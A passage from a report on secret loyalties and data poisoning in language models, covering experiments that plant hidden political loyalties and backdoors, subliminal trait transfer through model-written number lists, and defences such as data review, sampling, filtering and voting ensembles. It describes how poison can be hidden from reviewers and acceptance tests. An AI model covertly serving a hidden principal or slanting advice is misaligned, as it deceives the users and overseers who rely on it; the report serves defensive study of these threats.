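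Lamerton and Roger then tested the models on new conversations written by a different model, so that familiar phrasing would not help. The loyalty appeared in 70.0%, 69.5% and 70.0% of the conversations that met both conditions, from the smallest model to the largest. It was absent from at least 97.5% of conversations without the activation condition and at least 99% of those about another politician. The language model that scored the conversations agreed with human labels on 45 of 50 and wrongly marked the loyalty as present in the other five, so the true activation rates are probably a little lower.

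For comparison, they used the same set-up to train a fixed-trigger backdoor into the 7-billion-parameter model. After an odd sentence about a sunset, the model had to declare its love for the politician. The backdoor began to work between 640 and 832 training examples and reached 100% by 896. They report that the loyalty needed the whole file of about 60,000 examples, about 67 times as many, to reach 70%.

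The ratio does not measure how much harder a loyalty is to plant. Lamerton and Roger tracked the backdoor's success rate during training and could see when it began to rise sharply. They report no such curve for the loyalty and no run with a smaller file, so 60,237 was enough, but the minimum could be much lower. The file also included the refusals, which teach restraint rather than loyalty.

The two tasks also differed in several ways. The backdoor had a fixed trigger and a fixed reply, while the loyalty required the model to judge a user's intentions over several turns, compose its own response and override its safety training. General A's planning assistant would not have to override its safety training, because ranking one reasonable plan above another breaks no safety rule. Teaching a model that mild slant might take much less data than teaching it to incite violence.

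Much of the data may have served to keep the behaviour hidden. A 7-billion-parameter model trained without the refusals showed the loyalty slightly more often in the right conversations (77%), but it also showed it in the wrong ones. These included 19% of conversations with extreme supporters of other politicians, mostly ones who resembled the principal, and 39% of conversations where the user wanted to act against the principal. Similarly, the simple backdoor went off on 21% of prompts without the trigger after about 1,000 examples, and it took 16,000 to bring that down to 1%. An attacker may therefore need many more examples to hide the behaviour during acceptance tests than to make it work.

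### Diluting the loyalty and looking for it in the data

Lamerton and Roger also trained three 7-billion-parameter models on a mix of the poisoned conversations and real user chats, with poisoned conversations making up 12.5%, 6.25% and 3.125% of the data. Each model saw poisoned conversations about 48,000 times, counting repeats, so only the amount of clean data changed, from roughly 340,000 to 1.5 million exposures. The loyalty appeared in 61.5%, 64.5% and 55.5% of the conversations where it was meant to appear. Each model was tested on 200 conversations, so these differences could be due to chance.

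This fits the pattern from the fixed-response experiments, where adding clean data did little to weaken the effect of a given amount of poison. Every model in the series was trained on at least about 48,000 poisoned examples, so the result does not show that a few hundred could plant a loyalty.

However, clean data may have weakened the loyalty in less familiar situations. An automated tester, given both the politician and the activation condition, generated its own conversations with the models. The undiluted 7-billion-parameter model showed the loyalty in 10 of 20 conversations, and the three diluted models together showed it in 3 of 60. That gap is too large to be chance, but the training mixtures differed in more than the share of poison. The share may matter for a loyalty that has to work in situations its makers did not foresee.

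Auditors who questioned the models found almost nothing unless they already knew who the principal was, and even then they found little. The loyalty was easier to detect in the training data. Lamerton and Roger drew 100 random conversations from each of the three mixtures and had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model from Anthropic, rate how concerning each conversation was as training data, from 1 to 5. The instructions did not mention loyalties or politicians. The table shows how many of the conversations rated 5 were actually poisoned, with a 95% Wilson confidence interval for that fraction.

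| Poison share | Poisoned items expected in 100 | Rated 5 and poisoned | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 12 to 13 | 5 of 7 | 36% to 92% |
| 6.25% | about 6 | 3 of 5 | 23% to 88% |
| 3.125% | about 3 | 1 of 3 | 6% to 79% |

This is good news for data review. A monitor that was cheap to run found poison in every sample without being given any description of what to look for. If planting a loyalty really takes tens of thousands of examples, an attacker has to get nearly all of them past reviewers, and Lamerton and Roger point out that a single flagged item is enough to start an investigation. Reviewers would have far fewer chances to catch an attack that needs 250 documents, like the gibberish backdoor in pretraining.

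But the result rests on 15 flagged conversations. The intervals are so wide that, at the lowest share, the monitor could be anything from nearly useless to very good. They also describe only its precision, the fraction of flagged items that were poisoned. A buyer who wants to rule out poison needs to know its recall, the fraction of poisoned items it catches, which Lamerton and Roger do not report. If the samples held about the expected number of poisoned items, the top rating caught between a third and a half of them.

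In each sample the monitor also gave its top rating to two clean conversations. Precision fell from 71% to 33% because the poison became rarer while the number of false alarms stayed the same. A team could look into two false alarms per hundred when checking a few thousand fine-tuning examples, but not when checking billions of web pages.

The poison was also unusually easy to spot because these conversations showed an assistant encouraging political violence, which would worry even a reviewer who had never heard of secret loyalties. Training data for General A's assistant could instead consist of competent staff papers that happen to favour his plans, each of which might look normal on its own. Other experiments have hidden poison in text with no visible connection to the planted behaviour.

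### Does a loyalty need more data?

The online essay *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that planting a loyalty probably takes more poisoned data than planting a fixed response. A model with a simple backdoor only has to connect a pattern with an output. A loyal model has to identify its principal, work out what would help that principal in unfamiliar situations, and judge when acting is worth the risk of exposure. Teaching this resembles teaching any goal that must hold across many contexts, which is difficult even for developers who do it openly. If a loyalty does take more data, traces of suspicious data are less alarming and filters have more chances to catch an attack.

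A commenter on the essay strongly disagreed, arguing that a capable model needs no further training to follow an instruction to secretly serve the Chinese Communist Party whenever a certain flower comes up unexpectedly. Pretraining has already taught the model what the party is, what the party wants and how a covert supporter would behave. Web text is also full of people, such as advertisers and propagandists, who push an agenda while trying to look neutral. On this view, poisoning only has to attach a cue to a role the model can already play, so a small amount of data should be enough. The commenter thought models also know enough about far more obscure organisations, and expected slightly less predictable behaviour without further training only if the organisation was fictional.

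The essay concedes that a model already knows what would benefit a party, but maintains that it is not already inclined to pursue it. An instruction in the prompt supplies that inclination directly, while poisoned training data has to create it and make it hold in settings unlike the examples. The essay acknowledges that how much harder this is remains an open empirical question.

The commenter's best evidence is an experiment by Betley and colleagues, who trained a model to answer as Adolf Hitler when a request came in a particular format. The training examples were harmless-looking biographical details that never gave his name. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that 90 such examples mixed with 3,000 harmless ones were enough to produce a persona that appeared only with the trigger. This is a broad change of behaviour from very little data. But, as the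 essay's author replied, playing a well-known figure on cue is very different from quietly advancing someone's interests.

Clarke and colleagues found something similar with a less famous character. They trained two small open models on 600 requests to name a bird. Each request started with the name Michael, and each answer was a bird name that went out of use after the 19th century. On their own, these examples had little effect. Then the team added 20,000 requests from other users, answered with bird names still in use today. After that, when "Michael" asked general questions unrelated to birds, the models answered like someone from the 19th century 72% and 77% of the time, as judged by a somewhat lenient model. They rarely did so for anyone else. With only 100 poisoned examples in a training set of the same size, the rate for one of the models was only 8%.

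Clean data therefore made the backdoor much stronger here, where in the other experiments it made little difference. Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple statistical model. If every example has both the name and a bird question, training cannot separate the two, and the old-fashioned style gets attached mainly to the bird questions. Clean examples with the same questions and different names show that the name is what matters. In the model, the strength of the backdoor is

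*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*P* + *c*/(*a* + *qN*)),

where *P* is the number of poisoned examples, *N* is the number of clean ones, *q* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, and *a* and *c* are constants, with *c* much the larger. Without clean data, the last term is large and *L* stays near zero however much poison there is. As similar clean data accumulates, that term shrinks away and *L* approaches 1/(1 + *c*/*P*), a ceiling that depends only on the poison count. The formula leaves some results unexplained, including a case in which 50,000 poisoned examples worked with no clean data at all.

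A reviewer who screens data in batches might test a vendor's file by fine-tuning a small model on it and checking how that model behaves. The file of 600 bird requests would have come close to passing this test, but it would have planted a backdoor once the developer mixed it with ordinary data of the same kind. Clarke and colleagues tested only small models in fine-tuning, so nobody knows how common the effect is in commercial training.

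Together, these experiments support the commenter on one point, that training can attach a broad, familiar manner of behaving to a cue with a few hundred examples or fewer. None of them trained the model to serve someone's interests. Lamerton and Roger did, but their model often failed to show the loyalty in conversations unlike its training data, which is the difficulty the essay's author had in mind.

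### An experiment that would decide it

To settle the dispute, researchers would have to plant loyalties using different numbers of poisoned examples, from about 100 to tens of thousands, and find how many each loyalty requires. They would also have to vary the trigger and the response separately. One set of models would learn a fixed reply to a code word, another a fixed reply to a situation such as lost communications, a third a loyalty that a code word activates, and a fourth a loyalty that the situation activates. If the third set needed about as many examples as the first, the commenter would be right that serving a principal adds little to the number required. Comparing the third set with the fourth would show how many of the 60,000 examples might have been used to teach the activation condition. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* calls for similar test models.

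The test questions would have to cover situations absent from the fine-tuning data. A model fine-tuned on procurement advice, for example, could face questions about promotions or troop movements. Otherwise a high score might only show that the model had learned a set of similar answers. The principals should include a world-famous leader, a general with a thin public record and an invented person, since the commenter's argument is strongest for the first and weakest for the last. This comparison may matter most for a military, because the people likely to benefit from a hidden loyalty include officers who rarely appear in a model's pretraining data.

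Testing would need only about 170 answers from each model to detect a gap like the one in General A's case (65% against 50%) four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level. Most of the compute would go to training, since each combination needs several runs with different random seeds. In *SilentCall*'s runs near the threshold, four models trained on the same mixture had success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%.

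## Calculations: what reading, sampling and filtering can rule out

In experiments so far, researchers have planted behaviours with anywhere from fewer than a hundred poisoned items to tens of thousands. A reviewer doesn't know in advance how many an attacker has used, but can use the size of the dataset and the time needed to check each item to calculate which amounts a review has a realistic chance of finding.

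### Reading everything

Some developers publish the size of their datasets. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes a collection of about 15 trillion tokens of English web text from 96 snapshots of the public web archive Common Crawl. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) describes a larger one of 24 trillion tokens in 23.6 billion documents. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six openly documented models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, puts the corpus shared by four of them at 22 trillion tokens.

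Suppose a person reads 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year. At three quarters of a word per token, FineWeb contains 11.25 trillion words. Reading them would take 45 billion minutes, or 750 million hours, or 375,000 person-years. An agency with 10,000 full-time readers would need more than 37 years. At an assumed $50,000 per reader per year, the work would cost about $19 billion.

The table applies the same reading speed to other datasets. For the two smallest it assumes two minutes per item.

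| Dataset | Size | Person-years to read once |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 15 trillion tokens | 375,000 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, pretraining | 20 trillion tokens | 500,000 |
| K2-Horizon, pretraining | 22 trillion tokens | 550,000 |
| Essential-Web | 24 trillion tokens | 600,000 |
| K2-Horizon, fine-tuning of the largest model | 330 billion tokens | about 8,000 |
| EdgeRunner 20B, military fine-tuning | 1.6 million records | 27 |
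| Lamerton and Roger's loyalty file | 60,237 conversations | 1 |

In a year, one person could read the whole file that planted a loyalty to a politician, and a small team could read all of EdgeRunner's military records. So a defence ministry that commissions its own fine-tuning data can have people read all of it if it keeps the set to a few hundred thousand items. It can't assume that people could also read all of the supplier's fine-tuning data. *K2-Horizon* reports 250 billion tokens of fine-tuning even for its 7-billion-parameter model, which is too much for people to read unless much of it is repetition.

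For most models, an outsider can calculate how long it would take to read the training data but cannot get the data. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documentation of 41 model releases against 24 criteria for disclosing pretraining. Thirty-seven releases gave the size of the data, but only three gave an adequate breakdown by subject area. Twenty-seven releases published the model's weights without the means to reproduce the model, and none of these gave enough information to reconstruct the data.

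### Reading a sample

Inspectors of grain or ammunition check a sample and draw conclusions about the rest. This works when defects are common. If a reviewer reads a random fraction *f* of a dataset that contains *P* poisoned items, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*P*.

For a 95% chance with *P* = 250, *f* must be 1 − 0.05^(1/250), or about 1.2%. In a corpus of 20 billion documents, slightly smaller than Essential-Web, that is about 240 million documents. An average Essential-Web document has about 1,000 tokens and takes three minutes to read, so reading the sample alone would take about 6,000 person-years.

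| Dataset | Poisoned items | Sample for a 95% chance of including one | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion web documents | 250 | 240 million | 6,000 person-years |
| 20 billion web documents | 2,500 | 24 million | 600 person-years |
| 20 billion web documents | 25,000 | 2.4 million | 60 person-years |
| 1.6 million fine-tuning records | 90 | 52,000 | about 10 months for one person |
| Any set with a 3.125% poison share | 1 in 32 | 95 | about 3 hours |

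The last row shows the lowest share of poisoned data at which Lamerton and Roger planted a loyalty. Someone reading that training mixture for an afternoon would very probably have come across a poisoned conversation. Reading a modest sample of a fine-tuning set is therefore a serious check if a loyalty needs that much poisoned data, but if 90 records are enough, one reader would need most of a year to get the same assurance about EdgeRunner's set.

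By the same reasoning, if a reviewer reads *n* random items and finds no poison, the true share of poison is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Suppose a team of 25 spends a year reading a million random documents from a web corpus of 20 billion and finds no poison. The team can rule out a poison share above 3 in a million, or about 60,000 documents. If the corpus held 250 poisoned documents, the team had only a 1.2% chance of reading any of them. Under the formula given earlier for a clean result, finding none lowers a 10% suspicion of poisoning to 9.9%.

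These figures assume that readers recognise every poisoned document they read. If they recognise only a fraction *r*, *f* in the formula becomes *fr*. If *r* is one in ten, the sample must grow to 12% of the corpus, or 2.4 billion documents. A reader who doesn't know the trigger may well recognise fewer than that, because a poisoned document written in ordinary prose doesn't show what it teaches a model.

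The number of poisoned documents can also exceed the number of pages an attacker wrote. Penedo and colleagues removed near-duplicates within each Common Crawl snapshot but kept copies that appeared in different snapshots, because models trained on the result scored better. A page that stays online for years can therefore enter the dataset many times. With more copies, a sample is more likely to include the page, and the model has more chances to learn from it.

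### What a filter would have to catch

Software can examine every document, so its results don't depend on which documents happen to be sampled. Its effectiveness depends on its recall and its false-positive rate, the share of clean documents it wrongly flags.

A filter with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would produce 20 million false alarms in a corpus of 20 billion documents. Even if it caught all 250 poisoned documents, they would make up one in 80,000 of those flagged. At the 2% rate of Lamerton and Roger's monitor, the filter would produce about 400 million false alarms.

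How much this matters depends on what the flags are for. A developer who only wants a clean model can delete everything the filter flags and lose 0.1% of the text. That is far less than developers already discard in ordinary quality filtering. Penedo and colleagues removed about 22% of their tokens in a single round and got better models. But a military also wants to know whether somebody tried to tamper with its supplier's data, and to find that out, someone has to examine the flagged text.

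Reading all 20 million flagged documents would take about 500 person-years. But one confirmed case is enough to raise the alarm, so investigators can read a sample. If the filter caught all 250 poisoned documents, a random 1.2% of the flagged pile has a 95% chance of including at least one. That sample is 240,000 documents, or six person-years of reading. A stronger model could read the pile first. If its false-positive rate is also 0.1%, it would pass on about 20,000 documents, which one person could read in six months. A chain of filters can therefore reduce the pile to a size people can read, as long as each filter can recognise the poison.

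Removing the poison is a harder task than finding one example of it. Suppose an attacker plants *P* items, and the planted behaviour fails to take hold if at most *T* of them reach the model. A filter with recall *R* lets through *P*(1 − *R*) items on average. To keep that number at *T* or below, the filter needs

*R* ≥ 1 − *T*/*P*.

In the 72-model experiment, the gibberish backdoor failed with 100 documents and worked with 250, which suggests setting *T* at 100. The middle column of the table shows the recall this requires, and the columns on either side show how much the required recall changes with *T*.

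| Items planted | Recall needed if *T* = 10 | If *T* = 100 | If *T* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 96% | 60% | none |
| 2,500 | 99.6% | 96% | 60% |
| 25,000 | 99.96% | 99.6% | 96% |

A mediocre filter would be enough against an attacker who plants only 250 documents, but an attacker who expects a filter will plant more. To get 250 documents past a filter with recall *R*, the attacker must plant 250/(1 − *R*), or 12,500 if recall is 98%. Planting that many is hard for someone who must publish each one on the open web, and the thousands of blocked documents are evidence that an investigator might find. An insider with write access to the dataset could add them with little extra effort.

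The value of 100 for *T* comes from one behaviour in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues made each poisoned document from an excerpt of ordinary text, the trigger and several hundred random tokens. *T* will differ for other behaviours. A fixed response planted in fine-tuning worked with fewer than 100 examples, so its *T* is lower, perhaps a few dozen. A covert command in an agent barely survived with 2,500 documents, so *T* for that behaviour may be in the thousands. Nobody has measured *T* for a loyalty. *T* may also not be a sharp boundary, since a backdoor that works on 1% of attempts may still be worth having.

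Random variation raises the required recall slightly. A filter with exactly 60% recall lets through 100 of 250 documents on average, so it lets through more than 100 nearly half the time. If a filter catches each document independently, it needs about 65% recall to let through 100 or fewer in 95% of cases.

It is generous to assume that the filter catches or misses each poisoned document independently, and this matters more than chance variation in how many it misses. The same author or model is likely to have written all the poisoned documents for one purpose, so they resemble one another. A filter will therefore catch nearly all of them or miss nearly all of them, depending on whether it recognises their style. A filter with an average recall of 96% over many kinds of poison may have a recall of zero for one kind.

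Confirming that a filter has high recall takes many planted test documents. To show with 95% confidence that it misses less than 0.4% of one kind of poison, a supplier has to plant about 750 examples, and the filter has to catch all of them.

### The price of a machine reading

Reading a whole corpus by machine has become cheap. To find educational pages, Penedo and colleagues had a large language model rate 460,000 web pages, trained a small classifier to imitate the ratings, and ran it over all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb. The run took 6,000 GPU-hours (a GPU is the type of chip used for such work), which would cost $18,000 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour. *Essential-Web v1.0* used a more capable language model, with 500 million parameters, to label every document by subject, page type and quality. That took about 90,000 GPU-hours, on 512 chips running for a week, and would cost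 $270,000 at the same price.

Neither tool has much understanding of what it reads. A modern language model would be a better judge, and its cost is easy to estimate. Reading takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. The largest K2-Horizon model uses 23 billion parameters at a time, so 20 trillion tokens would take

2 × 23 billion × 20 trillion ≈ 9 × 10^23 operations.

A current GPU doing 558 trillion operations a second, a rate that one research team achieved in its own training runs, would need about 460,000 hours for the reading, which would cost $1.4 million at $3 an hour. If the chips ran at a third of that speed, which is plausible for a model of this design, it would cost about $4 million. If a commercial provider charged ten cents per million tokens, the reading would cost $2 million, and the total would rise in proportion to the price. Having the model write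 out its reasoning about each document would cost a good deal more, because 500 tokens per document adds up to 10 trillion tokens of new text.

These sums are small compared with a defence programme's budget or the cost of training. By the usual estimate, training takes about six operations per parameter per token, three times as many as reading. Even if the model reading the data were as large as the one being trained, the review would add about a third to the computation needed for pretraining. A model a tenth of that size would add about 3%.

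A ministry could therefore reasonably ask a supplier to have a capable model read every pretraining document. How much that review is worth depends on the model's recall on poison it has never seen.

### A pretraining filter that worked

The best-documented attempt to keep unwanted material out of pretraining is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which filtered training data to try to produce models that know little about topics related to biological weapons. Unlike poisoned data, the filtered material was genuine scientific knowledge that nobody had planted to deceive the researchers. But the paper reports the filter's error rates and how much compute the filtering took, and it tests whether the filtering worked by training models on the filtered data.

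The filter had two stages. For the first, a language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 papers that experts had marked as sensitive. After a second check and some pruning, 6,178 terms remained. A program searched every training document for these terms. Documents with fewer than two of them, about 92% of the pretraining data, were kept without going to the second stage. The search only matches text, so it takes almost no compute.

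In the second stage, a small language model called ModernBERT classified the documents that the first stage had held back as sensitive or ordinary. O'Brien and colleagues had trained it on about 198,000 labelled examples. Some were the experts' papers, and others were the same papers rewritten as lectures, exams or articles, because dangerous material on the web might not look like a journal article.

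In tests, the list of terms alone caught 98% of the sensitive documents, but only 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged were sensitive, depending on the test set. The precision and size of the harder set imply that the list flagged about two thirds of the clean documents there. O'Brien and colleagues had filled that set with difficult cases, such as general biology papers and web pages that contained listed terms.

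They accepted this because they had decided to remove too much rather than too little. The stricter version of their filter used the list alone and deleted 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of those for a shorter final phase. Adding the second stage in the final phase reduced the share deleted there to 4.96%. Building and running the filter took at most 0.83% as much computing as training the model. Filtering the 410 million pretraining documents took 80 GPUs about a day and a half.

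The filtered models had learned little about the subject. On a test in which a model rated each possible answer without being shown the others, an unfiltered model scored 36% and the strictly filtered one 24%, about the same as guessing. On multiple-choice questions, where guessing would score 25%, the score fell from 43% to 35%. The average on tests of general ability barely changed, from 56.1% to 55.5%. O'Brien and colleagues then trained the filtered models on 300 million tokens of the removed material, and the models still did not match an unfiltered one.

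So a developer can filter pretraining data at scale with recall near 98%, using little compute and without degrading the model. By the formula above, 98% recall is enough to stop an attacker who plants 2,500 documents when *T* is 100. But that recall is hard to achieve for poison.

### Why a known topic is easier than an unknown poison

O'Brien and colleagues began with 24,453 papers that specialists had already identified as material to remove. They used these papers to choose the terms for the list, train the classifier and measure recall. Someone looking for a hidden loyalty has no comparable set of examples and does not know the principal, the trigger or the style of the documents.

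Those papers also name their subject openly. A virologist writes "polyomavirus" because that is the name of the virus. An attacker can choose words meant to get past the filter, and someone inside the company can run drafts through the filter before planting them.

The two problems also differ in how much leakage is acceptable. The test set contained about 10,800 sensitive documents, and at 98.2% recall the filter misses about 190 of them. This is unimportant for technical knowledge, because no model becomes an expert in virology from 190 papers. But 190 poisoned documents would be nearly twice the number that failed to install the gibberish backdoor.

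O'Brien and colleagues themselves give a reason to be careful about extending their result. When other teams filtered out toxic and harmful text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a small part of its data, but fails for what they call propensities, which a model can pick up from almost anywhere. Examples of propensities are rudeness, a willingness to help with harmful requests, and adherence to a set of principles.

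A hidden loyalty combines a precise activation condition with a propensity to favour somebody. If the condition is a code word that appears only in the poisoned documents, a model that never sees those documents can't learn it. Filtering should therefore work as well for the code word as it did for virology, provided the filter finds the documents. But a model can also learn how favouritism sounds from ordinary text, which is full of flattery, partisanship and propaganda. No filter could remove all of that, and a model trained without it would be poor at analysing propaganda.

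A ministry could still search for some poison by topic. It could list people and organisations who might plausibly be principals, as O'Brien and colleagues listed terms, and extract every document that mentions a name on the list. The search would return millions of documents for a head of state, but perhaps only a few hundred for General A, who has little public record. Two analysts could read those in a week, and an unexpected cluster of admiring articles about an obscure officer would stand out. The search would miss any poison that doesn't name its principal, or whose principal the ministry didn't think to list. Selecting only trusted sources avoids the need to recognise poison, but it excludes much of the web.

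### Guarantees that don't depend on finding the poison

A different line of research tries to limit what poison can do, whether or not anyone finds it. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proved a guarantee for models that sort inputs into categories. The method has three steps:

1. A fixed rule assigns each training item to one of *k* groups. The rule looks only at the item itself, so adding or removing one item never moves another.
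2. The developer trains *k* separate models, one on each group.
3. To classify a new input, all *k* models vote, and the category with the most votes wins.

Each poisoned item is assigned to one group, so it can corrupt only one model and change only one vote. If the winning category leads the runner-up by *m* votes, each corrupted model can cut that lead by at most two, by switching its vote from the winner to the runner-up. Fewer than *m*/2 added items therefore cannot change the answer, whatever they contain.

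To withstand 250 poisoned items, the lead has to be above 500, which requires more than 500 models even if they all agree. If they split 80 to 20, the lead is 60% of *k*, so *k* has to be at least 834. If the attacker alters existing items instead of adding new ones, each alteration counts as one removal and one addition, so the required lead doubles.

Levine and Feizi tested the method on small image datasets. The results show the price of the guarantee.

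| Task | Models | Training images per model | Accuracy of the vote | Added or removed images that half the test answers withstand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 50 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 20 | 93.4% | 509 |
| Colour photographs | 50 | 1,000 | 70.2% | 9 |
| Colour photographs | 250 | 200 | 55.7% | 5 |
| Colour photographs | 1,000 | 50 | 44.5% | no guarantee for half |

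Digits are easy enough to recognize that a model can learn something from 20 examples. With 3,000 models, the vote was right 93% of the time, even though each model alone was right about half the time. Photographs are harder to recognize, and splitting them among more models made each model so weak that the votes spread across different answers and the guarantee shrank.

This defense is harder still to apply to language models. Dividing 20 trillion tokens among 501 models gives each about 40 billion. By the common rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 2 billion parameters, far smaller than a military would want for a planning assistant. Every question would also have to go to all 501 models. The theorem covers a choice among fixed categories, but a language model writes free text, so a developer would have to make each question multiple choice or have the models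 vote on every token.

Even on a question with set options, the guarantee disappears where a subtle loyalty would operate. General A's assistant was meant to sway the choice between plans that an honest assistant would rank about equally. On such a question the honest models would split nearly evenly, so the lead would be close to zero and a few corrupted votes could decide the outcome. The vote is most secure on questions with an obvious answer, where a staff officer would notice a wrong answer anyway.

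Another method might do somewhat better, but perhaps not much. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit that would apply to every defence. If a learner needs at least *n* clean examples to get a prediction right, then the number of poisoned examples it can withstand when trained on *N* examples is at most proportional to *N*/*n*. If the conjecture is true, voting by groups comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee, as long as the individual models learn as efficiently as they can. For an ability that takes a quarter of the corpus to learn, *N*/*n* is four, and a bound of that order would be far below 250.

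Guarantees become much stronger when a developer can trust part of the data. In a second version of the method, Levine and Feizi assumed that an attacker could change the labels on the photographs but not the photographs themselves, so every model could learn from the full set of unlabelled images. With 1,000 models, the vote was 89% accurate, and half the test answers withstood 392 changed labels, whereas the best figure for photographs in the original version was nine.

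Something similar might work for a military that trusts its base model and worries only about the fine-tuning records. Dividing EdgeRunner's 1.6 million records among 300 copies of one model would give each copy about 5,300. To withstand 90 poisoned records, the winning answer would need to lead by more than 180 votes, so slightly more than 80% of the copies would have to agree. This is only a calculation, and the method would protect multiple-choice judgements rather than essays, but the training would be affordable because each record is still used only once. The guarantee would not cover poison in the base model, which all 300 copies would share.

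Voting also assumes that the poisoned items can be counted and that each one affects a single group. A compromised model that writes training data for other models breaks these assumptions, because it can produce millions of items that spread across every group. *K2-Horizon* reports that models wrote about 10 trillion of its pretraining tokens.

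## Model-generated training data: traits carried by harmless-looking text

Models now generate much of the text that other models train on. Researchers call this text synthetic data, the model that generates it the teacher, and the model that trains on it the student. Since 2025, experiments have shown that a student can pick up a teacher's preferences from text unrelated to those preferences, such as lists of numbers. A reviewer of synthetic data therefore has to judge the teacher as well as the text.

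### How much of the data models write

Models wrote roughly 45% of the tokens in the pretraining corpus that four of the K2-Horizon models share. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning also rely heavily on model-written text, as in Nemotron 3 Ultra's recipe.

The clearest public example from defence is EdgeRunner 20B, which was trained on 1.6 million model-written questions and answers. An officer could check each answer against its source document and correct the mistakes. But many questions have several correct answers, which differ in wording, order and emphasis. If the model that wrote the answers were slightly biased towards General A, the bias might affect which correct answer it produced, even on a question about fuel consumption, and the officer would find nothing to correct.

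### Subliminal learning

Cloud, Le and colleagues tested whether such choices can pass on a preference in *Subliminal Learning* (July 2025). Their basic experiment has four steps:

1. They instruct a model to love owls. The instruction goes in the system prompt, a standing text that the model reads before each request.
2. This teacher continues lists of arbitrary numbers. A program discards any answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
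3. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about owls.
4. They ask this student to name its favourite animal.

The student names the owl far more often than before. *It's Owl in the Numbers*, a follow-up study by Zur, Loftus and colleagues, found a success rate of about 60% in tests with OpenAI's small model GPT-4.1 nano. Students trained on lists from the same model without the owl instruction showed no such change, so the preference must have come through the teacher's lists.

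The effect was strongest with numbers, but it also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code or step-by-step reasoning. A teacher also passed on its preference when it had acquired that preference through fine-tuning instead of an instruction. More worryingly, a teacher with a general tendency towards harmful answers passed that on too.

Cloud and colleagues also looked for the trait in the data, but language models could not reliably tell which lists came from the biased teacher, and a model that read many of the lists in its prompt did not take on the preference. In a later version of the experiment, Clarke and colleagues removed every list that contained any of 13 numbers with obvious associations, including 666 and 911, and the student models still acquired the teacher's traits.

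A whole dataset can reveal more than a single list. Zur and colleagues counted how often certain numbers appeared in each dataset and could match many of the datasets to their animals. But they knew which animals to consider and had a dataset for each, whereas a reviewer looking for an unknown loyalty has neither a list of candidates nor datasets to compare.

The effect was reliable only when the teacher and student came from the same base model. It almost disappeared when Cloud and colleagues trained a Qwen model on lists from GPT-4o.

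### Why a student cannot move away from its teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain this limit. It covers a teacher and a student that start from the same weights and each take one small training step. The argument is easiest to follow with a squared-error loss, meaning that the student trains to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's:

1. The teacher's step changes its weights by a small amount *t*, in the direction that strengthens the trait.
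2. On any training input, this changes the teacher's output by about *Jt*. The matrix *J* records how much each output changes when each weight changes.
3. The student then takes a step to bring its own output closer to the teacher's. That step changes its weights by *s* = *ηJ*ᵀ*Jt*, where *η* is a small positive number that sets the step's size.
4. The inner product of the two changes is *t* · *s* = *η*‖*Jt*‖². The right-hand side is a sum of squares times a positive number, so it can't be negative.

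A negative product would mean that the student had moved away from the teacher. The product can be zero if the training inputs don't involve the weights that changed. Otherwise, the student moves at least slightly towards the trait. The argument holds whatever the inputs are about.

Suppose a model has only two weights, and the trait is mainly a change in the second, so that *t* = (0.1, 1). Output on number lists depends mostly on the first weight, so *J* = (1, 0.1). The teacher's output changes by 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, and the student's weights change in proportion to 0.2 × (1, 0.1) = (0.2, 0.02). Most of this change is in the weight that matters for number lists, but its inner product with *t* is positive (0.04), so the student has also moved slightly towards the trait.

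*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that the theorem's proof assumes a single step from a shared starting point, while real fine-tuning takes many steps. The theorem also assumes that the student learns from the teacher's exact outputs, but in the number experiments it learns only from tokens sampled from the teacher. The theorem therefore makes the effect less surprising but does not predict its size.

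The theorem also helps identify which kinds of synthetic data deserve the most suspicion. It is relevant when a company fine-tunes a model on the output of a closely related one, which is fairly common because developers often get better results by starting a student from weights derived from its teacher. The theorem does not apply when pretraining starts from random weights, as it usually does, because the new model shares no starting point with the older models that wrote part of its text. It also does not apply to the Chinese teachers in Nemotron 3 Ultra's fine-tuning, which come from different base models.

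### Three explanations of the hidden signal

Zur and colleagues suggest that the preference travels through pairs of entangled tokens. A language model's vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, but the model represents them in a space of only a few thousand dimensions, so they can't all be independent. Raising the probability of "owl" also slightly raises the probability of certain numbers, such as 087, and vice versa. A teacher model that has a preference for owls therefore produces 087 slightly more often than it otherwise would. A student model that learns to do the same also becomes more likely to produce "owl".

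To test this, they skipped the training and told the open model Qwen2.5-7B that it loved a certain number. When the number was 23, the probability that the model would name the cat as its favourite animal rose from 1% to 90%. This prompting worked for 12 of 18 animals, while training on number lists had worked for 7. They also stopped the teacher from choosing improbable tokens, which cut the success rate for owls in GPT-4.1 nano from 60% to about 28%. This suggests that rare entangled numbers are only part of the explanation.

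Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* that the effect does not need entangled tokens. They traced it to "divergence tokens", the rare places where teacher models with different biases would have written different tokens. Leaving these out of training removed most of the effect. A reviewer could exclude these tokens only by knowing which biases to compare.

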